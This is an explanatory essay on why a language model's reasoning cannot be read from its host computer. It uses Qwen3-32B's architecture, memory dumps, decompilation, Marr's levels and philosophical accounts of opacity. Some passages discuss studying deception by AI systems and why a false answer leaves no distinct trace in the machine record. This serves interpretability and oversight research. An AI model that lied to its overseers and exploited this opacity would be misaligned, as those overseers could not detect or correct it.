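# Why an AI system's reasoning cannot be read directly from the computer that runs it

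## What is running when a language model answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. When someone types a question, the program produces an answer one word or piece of a word at a time by doing arithmetic on a very large collection of numbers. The arithmetic happens on a host computer, a physical machine with processors, memory and ordinary software. Whoever controls that machine can copy every number in it, but no one can generally tell from those numbers what the model is reasoning about.

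This is puzzling, because there is a simple argument that it ought to be easy:

1. Everything the model computes is in the state of the host computer.
2. The owner of the host computer can read that state.
3. Therefore the owner can read the model's reasoning.

Both premises hold up well. The machine overwrites most of the intermediate numbers within a fraction of a second, so the owner has to save them on purpose, but nothing prevents that. Layers of software don't block the owner's access either. (A customer who reaches the model through a website does lack access, but that is a different problem.) The weak point is the word "read", which means copying numbers out when applied to the machine's state but understanding them when applied to the reasoning. The later sections examine the step from "can be read" to "can be understood", which requires some familiarity with the numbers themselves.

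### An example anyone can download

Qwen3-32B is convenient to examine because its numbers are public. Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, released it in April 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download, run and change it. It is well behind the best systems of late 2026, and Qwen has since released newer models such as Qwen3.8-27B. But most of the strongest models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect their numbers.

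Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, according to Qwen's model card. Parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training that determine what the network computes. The model's download is 65.5 gigabytes, nearly all of it weights stored at two bytes each.

The weights stay the same from one question to the next. For each input, the network also computes a great many temporary numbers, called activations. A copy of the weights therefore contains no trace of any conversation. Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at an answer also needs the activations for that answer, or the exact input to recompute them.

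### From a question to lists of numbers

The prompt "What is the capital of France?" appears in the sample code on the model's download page. A small program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each word here is probably one token and the question mark another, which makes seven. The software also adds a few marker tokens to show where the user's message starts and stops, and these go through the same steps as the rest. Each token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary, which has 151,669 entries according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

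The model then replaces each token number with a row of 5,120 numbers from a large table of weights. The row for "France" is the same whether the sentence is about capitals, wine or football, so at this point the model has seven lists, none of which depends on the other tokens.

Those seven lists are the starting state of what researchers call the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. Each list stays 5,120 numbers long throughout. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, which run one after another. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a paper on the numbers that models keep in memory as they run, gives the same number of layers and list length, taken from the model's published configuration. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first in an attention step and then in a feed-forward step. Before each step, the layer rescales the list to keep its numbers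 within a reasonable range.

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies a token's list by three matrices (grids of weights) to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. In Qwen3-32B each of these has 128 numbers. To update the question mark at the end of the prompt, a head compares the question mark's query with the key of every token so far. For each key, it multiplies the first number in the query by the first number in the key, the second by the second, and so on, then adds the products to get a score. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

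The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Another matrix combines the outputs of the layer's 64 heads into a list of 5,120 numbers, and the layer adds that list to the question mark's residual stream. Qwen3 also rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position, so that word order affects the result. When a head processes a token, it uses only that token and earlier ones. After a few layers, the question mark's residual stream can contain information about "France" and "capital", although the question mark's own row in the table had nothing to do with either.

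### One feed-forward step by hand

The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It consists of hidden units that researchers call neurons, by loose analogy with the brain, and each neuron's activation is a single number. A reader could work through the whole step on paper if the residual stream had two numbers instead of 5,120 and the layer had two neurons.

Suppose the token's list is (3, 1). Neuron A has incoming weights 0.5 and 1, and neuron B has incoming weights −1 and 2. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up:

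- Neuron A: 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5
- Neuron B: −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1

The computer then applies a rule that makes the step more than plain multiplication. The simplest such rule turns negative results into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so A has an activation of 2.5 and B has an activation of 0.

Each neuron also has outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. A's are 0.2 and −0.4, and B's are 0.1 and 0.3. Neuron A contributes 2.5 × (0.2, −0.4) = (0.5, −1), and B contributes nothing. The layer adds this to the token's original list, which becomes (3.5, 0).

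Suppose the same layer now runs on a different token, with the list (1, 2). Neuron A gives 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 again. Neuron B gives −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3, so this time it is active and contributes 3 × (0.1, 0.3) = (0.3, 0.9). The two contributions sum to (0.8, −0.1), and the token leaves with (1.8, 1.9). Neuron A had the same activation for two different inputs, so an observer can't tell from its 2.5 alone which input the layer received. Even in a network this small, working out what A is for requires looking at more than A.

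The real model does the same with 5,120 inputs and 25,600 neurons in every layer, but its rule is slightly more complex. Qwen3 uses a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, so it computes two sums from the same inputs. The first sum goes through a smooth curve instead of a sharp cut at zero, which would turn 2.5 into about 2.31 and −1 into about −0.27. The neuron's activation is that result multiplied by the second sum.

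*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of six other open models, counts a model's neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the number of neurons in each. By this count, Qwen3-32B has 64 × 25,600, or 1,638,400, neurons. The seven tokens of the question about France therefore produce about 11.5 million neuron activations before the model produces the first word of an answer. The feed-forward steps in each of the 64 layers also use three matrices of 5,120 by 25,600, which together hold about 25.2 billion weights, a little over three quarters of the model's total.

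Other language models share this basic structure. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Raschka compares recent designs such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 with GPT-2 from 2019 and finds them surprisingly similar in structure. The most common major difference is the mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward step into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. The largest Qwen model in the same series has 128 such blocks per layer and uses 8 at a time. Qwen3-32B has a simpler, dense design, in which every neuron takes part for every token. Makers of proprietary models publish much less about their designs, so how closely those match is partly guesswork.

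### Choosing a token, then another

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more large matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. If training has gone well, tokens that could sensibly begin the answer, such as "The" or "Paris", score high, and nearly all others score low.

Ordinary software then chooses a token. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula and draws a token at random, with adjustments that the operator can set. Qwen's recommended settings for short answers without written reasoning include a "temperature" of 0.7, which means the software first divides the scores by 0.7. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 5 and 3, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12% without the division and about 95% and 5% with it. The recommended settings also keep at most the 20 most likely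 tokens, and among those only as many as it takes, starting with the most likely, to reach a combined probability of 80%. In the two-token example, only one token remains, so the choice is not random. When the scores are closer, more than one token can remain, and the same weights can produce differently worded answers to the same question.

The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole procedure again, now with eight tokens instead of seven, until the model produces a token that marks the end. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. For Qwen3-32B, these amount to 131,072 numbers per token, according to *Positions Are Not Facts*. They are also part of the machine's state, so an engineer could copy them with a debugger or a memory dump.

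Qwen3-32B can also write out its reasoning before it answers. In what Qwen calls thinking mode, the model puts this text, which researchers call a chain of thought, between two special markers and then gives its final answer. In Qwen's example, the user asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberries". The text between the markers begins by restating the question, and the answer after it is three. The model generates the chain of thought in the same loop as the rest of its output, drawing one token at a time and using each token as input for the next round. When the user asks a follow-up question, Qwen's template leaves the earlier chain of thought out of the record.

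A model's reasoning can mean two things. One is the chain of thought, which is in plain English and which anyone with the text can read. The other is the computation in the activations, which happens for every token whether or not the model writes a chain of thought. How far the chain of thought can be trusted as an account of that computation is a separate question. The opening argument is about the activations, since only the machine's owner has them, not someone reading the text.

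### Where the weights come from

Nobody chose the weights of Qwen3-32B, unlike weights such as 0.5 and −0.4 in the example worked by hand. Programmers wrote the architecture, which is the sequence of steps above and the sizes of all the lists and matrices. The file where Qwen records those sizes is 728 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and the whole download is about ninety million times bigger. Programmers also wrote the code that carries out the steps, which is the same for every model of this design.

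The architecture alone does not make a useful model. Keras, a software library for building neural networks, includes a version of the Qwen3 design, which by default creates a "randomly initialized" model, according to Keras' *Qwen3Backbone model* page. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default standard deviation of 0.02 for the random starting weights, which are centered on zero. With these weights, the model still runs its input through all 64 layers, but it produces gibberish.

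Training turns the random numbers into useful ones. The training program gives the network a piece of real text and compares the probabilities it computes for the next token with the token that actually follows. The error is usually calculated as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, so a probability of 10% gives an error of about 2.30, and 50% gives about 0.69. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would reduce the error, and moves all the weights a little in those directions, a method called gradient descent.

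In the small network, neuron A was active for the input (3, 1), so its outgoing weights affected the result, and one such correction might change the 0.2 to 0.201. Neuron B had an activation of 0, so a small change to its weights would not have affected the error on that example, and training leaves them unchanged until another input activates B. Over many examples, a neuron's role comes to depend on the whole history of inputs that activated it and on what all the other neurons were doing at the time.

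According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. All of the models were trained first on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages and dialects, then on about 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text with more science, code and reasoning problems, and finally on long documents. Qwen then trained its larger models on examples of long written reasoning and used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that outputs with good scores become more likely. The smaller models learned in part from the outputs of the larger ones.

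People made important decisions at every stage, including which texts to include, what to reward and when to stop. But nobody decided that a certain neuron in layer 40 should have something to do with capital cities, and no design document explains it. Gyges makes a similar distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* The makers understand the mathematics of the network, the training method and the objective, because they had to write those down, but they do not deeply understand what training produced. Nobody can work out from the training code which poem a model will write without running the model. Engineers normally reverse engineer a product because another company keeps the design secret, but Gyges points out that the makers of language models have to reverse engineer their own.

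## Levels of description in a computer, and what each one shows

Anyone reverse engineering a language model first has to decide what to look at. At the same moment on the same machine, voltages are changing in transistors, a processor is carrying out instructions, a network is multiplying matrices and a model is answering a question about France. These are all true descriptions of one event, each at a different level of description. A level of description is a way of describing a system that has its own vocabulary, and engineers use different instruments for different levels.

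### From the transistors to the answer

Suppose a user asks Qwen3-32B, "What is the capital of France?" The model is running on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips that carry out many multiplications at once.

The lowest level is the transistors, which act as tiny switches. Engineers traditionally check circuits at this level by touching a logic probe to a wire, and a light shows whether the voltage is high or low. Modern GPUs have tens of billions of transistors, far too small to touch, so chip makers rely on simulations and built-in test circuits instead. A complete record of every switch would be a very long list of ones and zeros, and an engineer would have to work up through several levels just to tell whether the chip was running a language model or a video game.

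The next level up is the machine instructions. A debugger pauses a program and displays the next instruction, along with the numbers in the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots). This is a good way to find out why a program crashed. While the model answered the question about France, the inspector would mostly see the chip multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Qwen3-32B uses nearly all of its weights once per token, or about 32 billion multiplications. At one multiplication per second, stepping through a single token would take about a thousand years.

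Programmers group instructions into kernels, short programs that a GPU runs in thousands of parallel copies to do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. A profiler lists the kernels in order and times them, so an engineer can find the slow steps. For Qwen3-32B, the list has a pattern that repeats 64 times, once for each layer. The list normally leaves out the numbers that the kernels process.

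The framework is the level above the kernels. It is the software library, such as PyTorch, in which researchers write networks. It lets an engineer attach a hook, a short function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and receives that layer's output. The hook receives seven rows of 5,120 numbers for the question, one row per token, in order. This is the first level at which an inspector can easily tell that certain numbers belong to the word "France" in layer 40. A hook can also change the numbers before the next layer uses them.

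The next level describes the network as mathematics, using lists of numbers, matrices and rules such as softmax. This description doesn't depend on the chip, so someone with the weights, the input and enough time could calculate the same scores on paper. They would know that a certain neuron has an activation of 2.5, but not what the neuron responds to.

A description of the model's reasoning belongs one level higher, at the level of algorithms and concepts. The model might identify the country in the question and then retrieve its capital, or it might complete "capital of France" as a common phrase, without treating France as a country at all. Both algorithms produce "Paris". No standard tool reads this level directly, the way a debugger reads instructions.

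The top level is behaviour, which can be observed in a log of questions and answers. The log shows that the model's answer was "Paris", and anyone can check that this is correct. It doesn't show which of the two algorithms produced the answer, although further questions, such as ones about obscure countries, could provide evidence.

### What a memory dump contains

The server's owner can also copy the machine's entire memory into a file, called a memory dump. An ordinary dump covers only the main processor's memory, but the weights are mostly in the GPUs' memory, so the owner has to copy both.

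The weights take up most of the space, at about 65.5 gigabytes. The activations of one token are tiny by comparison, even if the engineer saves nearly all of them:

- the residual stream at the start and after each of the 128 additions: 129 × 5,120 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes
- the neuron activations: 1,638,400 numbers, or 3.3 megabytes
- the keys and values: 131,072 numbers, or 0.3 megabytes

Together they come to about 4.9 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of what the weights need.

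Tools display a dump as rows of bytes, with each byte as two characters in base 16 (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). The small network with two neurons, A and B, fits into three rows in the two-byte number format that Qwen3-32B uses:

```
00000000  00 3f 80 3f 80 bf 00 40  4d 3e cd be cd 3d 9a 3e  |.?.?...@M>...=.>|
00000010  40 40 80 3f 20 40 00 00  00 3f 80 bf 60 40 00 00  |@@.? @...?..`@..|
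00000020  80 3f 00 40 20 40 40 40  4d 3f ca bd e6 3f f3 3f  |.?.@ @@@M?...?.?|
```

The left column gives the position in memory. The first row holds the network's eight weights. For example, 00 3f is 0.5, 80 3f is 1, and 80 bf is −1. The last weight, 9a 3e, is 0.3, stored as about 0.3008 because two bytes hold only two or three significant digits. The second row holds the numbers for the token (3, 1) as it passes through the layer. In order, they are the token's two numbers, neuron A's activation of 2.5 (20 40), neuron B's activation of 0, the two numbers that the layer adds, and the two that leave it. The third row has the same layout for the token (1, 2), and 20 40 also appears there.

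The bytes don't show that the first row holds weights and the other two hold activations. The pair 80 3f appears in all three rows and means 1 each time, but it is a weight in the first row and part of a token's list of activations in the other two.

The column on the right shows the same bytes as text. An engineer examining an ordinary program might well look there first, because error messages, file names and sometimes passwords are readable in it. A dump of the whole server would also contain some readable text, including the question about France, because the ordinary software around the network stores it. The weights and activations appear as stray punctuation. The weights of Qwen3-32B would fill about 4.1 billion rows like these.

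Turning the bytes back into matrices is routine. Qwen distributes the weights in a format called safetensors, which records a name and a size for every matrix. An engineer can tell where a matrix fits into the architecture from its name, such as "model.layers.40.mlp.down_proj.weight". But the file has no names for the 25,600 neurons that this example matrix connects to the residual stream.

### Why a decompiler does not help

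Ordinary programs also end up as bytes, and people routinely reverse engineer them. Suppose a programmer at a bank writes a rule that rejects a payment if the amount is greater than the daily limit. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, turns this rule into a comparison and a jump to another part of the program. The released version usually lacks the names "amount" and "daily limit". A decompiler, which translates in the other direction, can still recover that the program calls a particular function if the first number is greater than the second. An analyst who watches that function reject payments can guess the missing names.

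Decompiling works on ordinary software because a decision made by the programmer survives as a branch in the program. Running a decompiler on the software around Qwen3-32B would recover only code for multiplying matrices, which is already public. The model's weights never had source code, since training produced them directly as numbers.

One exception is a network whose weights started out as a program. In late 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, could write out all the weights of a small network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment and then tried to reverse it. They asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to each translate one of these networks into Python code without running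 the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Two of the network's units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. In the version from the MIT report, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero.

By contrast, a trained network for the same game uses nearly all of its weights, and most of them are small. To see how much a model could read from trained weights, Goworek and colleagues trained networks of the same design on three new games and showed Astra the weights. Astra mostly missed how the games work. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it thought the player hits a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and do nothing. A person can also see the layout in a simple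 heatmap, because each weight in the first layer of these networks belongs to a known square of the board.

The comparison is imperfect because the models could use Python to analyse the Breakout weights, whereas Astra had no tools for the trained ones. The project also took three days, the networks are tiny, and AI models wrote most of the code. Still, the result fits the view that decompiling works when there was a program to begin with. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens reading weights without running the network to reading a program. This analogy fits Astra's Breakout network well, but fits trained weights much less well.

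Another idea is to train a second network as the decompiler. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asks why researchers don't simply learn a function from weights to interpretations, since the weights and architecture fully determine what a network does. Much of the earlier work of this kind recovered less, such as the training settings or how well the network would do on a test.

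### The same instructions for a true answer and a false one

A debugger can also show which way an ordinary program's decision went. For example, a dishonest billing program that displays the correct total only to auditors runs different instructions for an auditor than for a customer, and a record of those instructions would reveal the deception.

A dense model has no branch of this kind. Suppose Qwen3-32B answers one prompt with "Paris" and wrongly answers another prompt of the same length with "Lyon", and each answer is a single token. The GPU runs essentially the same kernels in the same order for both prompts, on matrices of the same size that contain different numbers. Similarly, when neuron B in the small network has an activation of 0 for the token (3, 1), the computer still multiplies B's outgoing weights by that 0.

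Operators take advantage of this regularity. Vultr, a cloud company, documents a way to run Qwen's model on eight NVIDIA GPUs with a setting that records stretches of GPU work once and replays them on new inputs. Replaying works because the steps depend on the number of tokens, not on what they mean.

There are two main exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts model, the record depends on the content because different tokens use different blocks. The largest Qwen3 model uses 8 of 128 blocks per layer for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations per layer. The combination carries a lot of information about the token, but an engineer would still have to find out what each block does before drawing any conclusion about the answer. The other exception is the length of the output. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning goes around the loop 2,000 times, and anyone with a profiler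 can count the repetitions. If false answers tended to be longer, the count would be weak evidence of falsehood, but a reader could get the same evidence from the text.

The record can also change completely while the network stays the same. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, has guides for running Qwen's 32B model on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's AI chips and Intel's. These chips have different instruction sets, so a debugger would show different instructions on each. On one of the Google systems, vLLM splits the model across four chips. A common way to do this is to give each chip 6,400 of each layer's 25,600 neurons and add up the results.

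The small network shows why splitting is harmless. For the token (1, 2), one chip could calculate neuron A's contribution and another neuron B's, and the sum would still be (0.8, −0.1). The same setup can also process up to 256 sequences at once, so that a single kernel may be working on the question about France and on many other people's questions. Through all of this the network computes nearly the same function. (It is only nearly the same because chips and batch sizes differ slightly in how they round.)

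### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists have long had a similar problem with brains, and many use a framework from David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*, which describes a system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps.

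*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers, so given 89 and 12, it should return 101. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or use binary numbers, in which the same sum is 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. At the implementation level, it could be made of gears or silicon.

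As long as the register works, a customer can't tell which algorithm it uses, but its mistakes can help. If the carrying mechanism broke, a decimal register would return 91 for this sum and a binary one would return 85. So a person can sometimes tell the algorithm from the register's behaviour, but only if they already have a list of candidates.

He and colleagues apply the same scheme to deception by AI systems. At the computational level, a researcher has to define what counts as lying for a model and identify what the lie achieves. Questions at the algorithmic level include how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them into an answer. At the implementation level, the researcher looks for the layers, units or attention heads that do this. An answer at one level does not settle the questions at the others. For example, a researcher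 could find units that are active during false answers and still not know whether they represent an intention to deceive or something else, such as uncertainty.

Researchers disagree about where the network's own numbers belong in this scheme. Units and attention heads are implementation according to He and colleagues, whereas Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, place neural networks at the algorithmic level and use symbolic systems, such as logic and grammar, to describe the problem at the computational level. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, thinks that Marr's book left a level out. An earlier version, which Marr published with Tomaso Poggio in 1976, had four levels, with a computational architecture between the algorithm and the hardware. According to Piccinini, Poggio explains that Marr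 dropped this level to keep things simple, and because researchers studying a nervous system have to study the one existing implementation anyway.

The extra level is useful for Qwen3-32B because the model has many implementations. Its matrix multiplications are the algorithm that the GPU carries out, but to someone asking how the model knows the capital of France, they are an implementation. This double role probably causes much of the confusion about whether a model is transparent. An engineer who says the algorithm is fully known may mean the matrix multiplications, while the person asking wants to know how the model produces the answer "Paris".

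### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard methods of analysis would reveal the higher levels of a system, given enough data from a lower one. They chose a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I and early Atari games consoles, and studied it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

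Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, which made an accurate simulation possible. The simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, for ten seconds each and treated each game as if it were a behaviour of an animal.

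First they imitated brain lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped exactly one for 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that stopped only one game implement simple general functions, such as addition, which that game happened to need at that moment and the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

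Correlations were misleading as well. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. They also tested Granger causality, a statistical method that checks whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but during *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

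Finally, they used a method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six underlying patterns. Some of these matched real signals inside the chip, including its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they don't show what an electrical engineering student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an adder and stores the result.

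Jonas and Kording's simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they mostly observed the start-up. They also couldn't make the chip repeat a single operation, and doing so would have made the lesions much easier to interpret. They say that knowing to look for adders would have helped a lot. They conclude that neuroscientists would not understand the chip using current approaches, but they leave open that better approaches could work.

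This result applies only partly to language models. It is unusually good evidence that complete access and plenty of data are not enough by themselves to understand a system, because the right answer was known in advance. It is weaker evidence that neural networks are hard to understand, because the games were software running on a general-purpose chip. The closest counterpart to that chip is the GPU, and the counterpart to *Donkey Kong* is Qwen3-32B. Damaging a GPU's transistors would reveal very little about how a model answers questions about France. But when researchers switch off a neuron in the network, they change something that training shaped for that model alone.

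A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, makes a related objection. Engineers designed the levels of a computer to be separate, so that the same game could run on new hardware and the same hardware could run other games. Training does not separate levels this way. It gradually adjusts the whole network according to the effect on the output, and the post suggests that this ties the internal parts more closely to things in the world. As support, it notes that researchers have found many interpretable units in language models and used some of them to steer the output predictably. The post presents this explanation as a guess and expresses doubt that anyone can yet give a thorough mechanical account of a language model or a brain.

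The objection to analogies between chips and networks seems right to me, but the pixel example is still a useful warning. A neuron that is active whenever the text mentions France may have no more to do with the answer than those transistors did with the brightness of the screen, and a language model has no official design to check against.

### Are the matrices already the algorithm?

A sceptic could say that there is no need to search for an AI system's algorithm because its owner already has it. An algorithm is a list of steps, and the architecture and weights together are an exact list of steps.

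The full set of weights and elementary operations is, in a sense, a complete description of a trained network, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019) agree in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, finds the sceptic's view coherent but rejects it because people use algorithms to explain processes to each other. He argues that an algorithm should therefore be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out.

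One of Seiller's examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18, leaving a remainder of 12, then 18 by 12, leaving 6, then 12 by 6, leaving 0. The answer is 6, the last remainder before 0. This short description covers every program that follows these steps, whether it finds each remainder by repeated subtraction or in some other way, and whatever computer it runs on.

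Seiller makes "succinct" precise by comparing sizes. Choose a function f that grows more slowly than n, in the sense that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if P implements some algorithm A such that

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

He doesn't commit to a particular f. If f were the square root, with sizes measured in bits, a 65.5-gigabyte network would need a description of about 90 kilobytes, or roughly 45 pages of text.

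He then argues that the share of programs of size n with f-succinct algorithms tends to zero as n grows, because there are too few short descriptions to cover all the programs. For example, there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, but fewer than 2^51 strings of 50 bits or less. If each short string describes one long one, fewer than one in 560 trillion of the long strings can have a description half its length or less.

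The argument depends on a fixed procedure for turning a description back into a program. Without one, "run this network" would count as a one-step algorithm for any network, because Seiller's basic definition lets a programmer fill in a step with any program. More importantly, the result is about programs in general, and trained networks are far from typical. The result applies to a network with random weights, but training selects weights that do something useful, often by capturing regularities in the data, and such weights could have a much shorter description. Seiller leaves open whether they do.

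A description can also be short and still be hard to understand. Qwen publishes lower-precision versions of the 32B model, including one that stores most weights in about 4 bits instead of 16. That file is much smaller but no easier to understand. A good description would have to be short and use terms that people can follow, and Seiller's formula measures only length.

For some tasks there may be no such description. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without access to any example images. Its networks got about 50% right, compared with about 97% for a trained network of the same design. Simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit got 82%. This is one model and one task, but it suggests that some of what a network learns in training is hard to put into a few rules. If that is true of much of Qwen3-32B,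 the sceptic is right that the matrices are the best algorithm available, and the owner is no closer to understanding the model's reasoning.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by connecting the network to a known algorithm from the start. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) does this in a case study on textures and examines whether the weights still have an explicit algorithmic meaning after training.

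For an existing model, a more realistic goal is a short description of one ability at a time. Even if no 45-page description could cover all of Qwen3-32B, one page might be enough to explain how it answers questions about capital cities. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the field's aim as finding a succinct algorithmic process that explains a model's decisions on a given task, but add that there is no precise notion of when such an interpretation is valid. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so two researchers can look at the same matrices and disagree about whether anyone has found the algorithm.

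## What "black box" means

Someone who thinks that nobody has found the algorithm in a network's matrices may well call the network a black box. The phrase spread among engineers during the Second World War. At MIT's Radiation Laboratory, they housed radar parts such as amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases, and a user only had to know what went in and what came out. People now use the phrase for secret credit scores, climate models and language models that anyone can download, and these are opaque for different reasons. At least three claims go by the same name:

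- **Withheld:** somebody has a full description of the system, such as its code or weights, and the person asking does not. Handing over a copy would solve the problem.
- **Too large to follow:** the person has the description and understands any part they look at, but can't get through all of it. More time or more readers would help.
- **Seen but not understood:** the person has the description and can look at any part of it, but doesn't know what the parts stand for or how they lead to the result. What is missing is a translation.

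Whether each claim is true depends on the person as well as the system. If a company offers Qwen3-32B through a website without naming the model, it withholds the model's internals from its customers, but an engineer who has downloaded the same model has every weight. More than one claim can be true at once.

### Four accounts of opacity

Philosophers of science took up the problem because of computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The first definition covers all three claims because it does not depend on why the person lacks the knowledge.

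Whether a system is a black box depends largely on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader needs and another finds too trivial to include. Likewise, the inputs and weights are enough for an engineer checking a neuron's arithmetic, but not for someone asking why the model answered "Paris".

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asks how anyone would recognize properties such as turbulence or temperature in its output, "a mountain of computer tape". A second computer could calculate the temperature from the tape, however long it was, because physicists know that temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules' motion. Nobody has a comparable general formula for working out a language model's reasoning from its activations.

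Under Humphreys's definition, opacity is all or nothing. San Pedro later argued in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it comes in degrees. *Opacity thought through*, also a later work, measures a method's opacity by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret. Reading code is a specialist skill, so most people could not follow the algorithm even if the company published it. Machine learning also optimizes over a very large number of dimensions at once, which does not match the way people reason and assign meanings. The list at the start of this section omits lack of skill because a person who cannot read code can hire someone who can, but there may be no expert who can bridge the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning.

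Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, examined what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable, and found that they meant several different things. One of these is transparency, an understanding of how the model works, which he divides further:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and do all the calculations for a prediction in a reasonable time.
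- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch in a decision tree might stand for patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training method well enough to prove things about it, such as that it always arrives at the same solution.

Lipton uses these definitions to dispute the common view that rule lists and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) are interpretable and neural networks are not. A long enough rule list is harder to simulate than a small network. "Reasonable time" is also ambiguous, because using a model can take far less work than reading it. A decision tree that reaches each answer through 20 yes-or-no questions can have 2^20 endpoints, more than a million.

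In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) examines what even the experts who build a system do not understand about it, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill. She distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm the program carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out) and run transparency (knowing what happened on a particular run, with its actual hardware and data).

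Scientists can lack any of these. Climate models collect "kludges", local fixes that work for no principled reason, and after enough of them nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model follows. Even when scientists know the algorithm, they can miss structural problems. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, and differences between the results led them to coding errors. Run transparency can fail when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, because reading the code would not reveal the change.

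### Where the accounts divide

All four authors treat opacity as a problem for people with limited time and particular ways of thinking. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people studying them.

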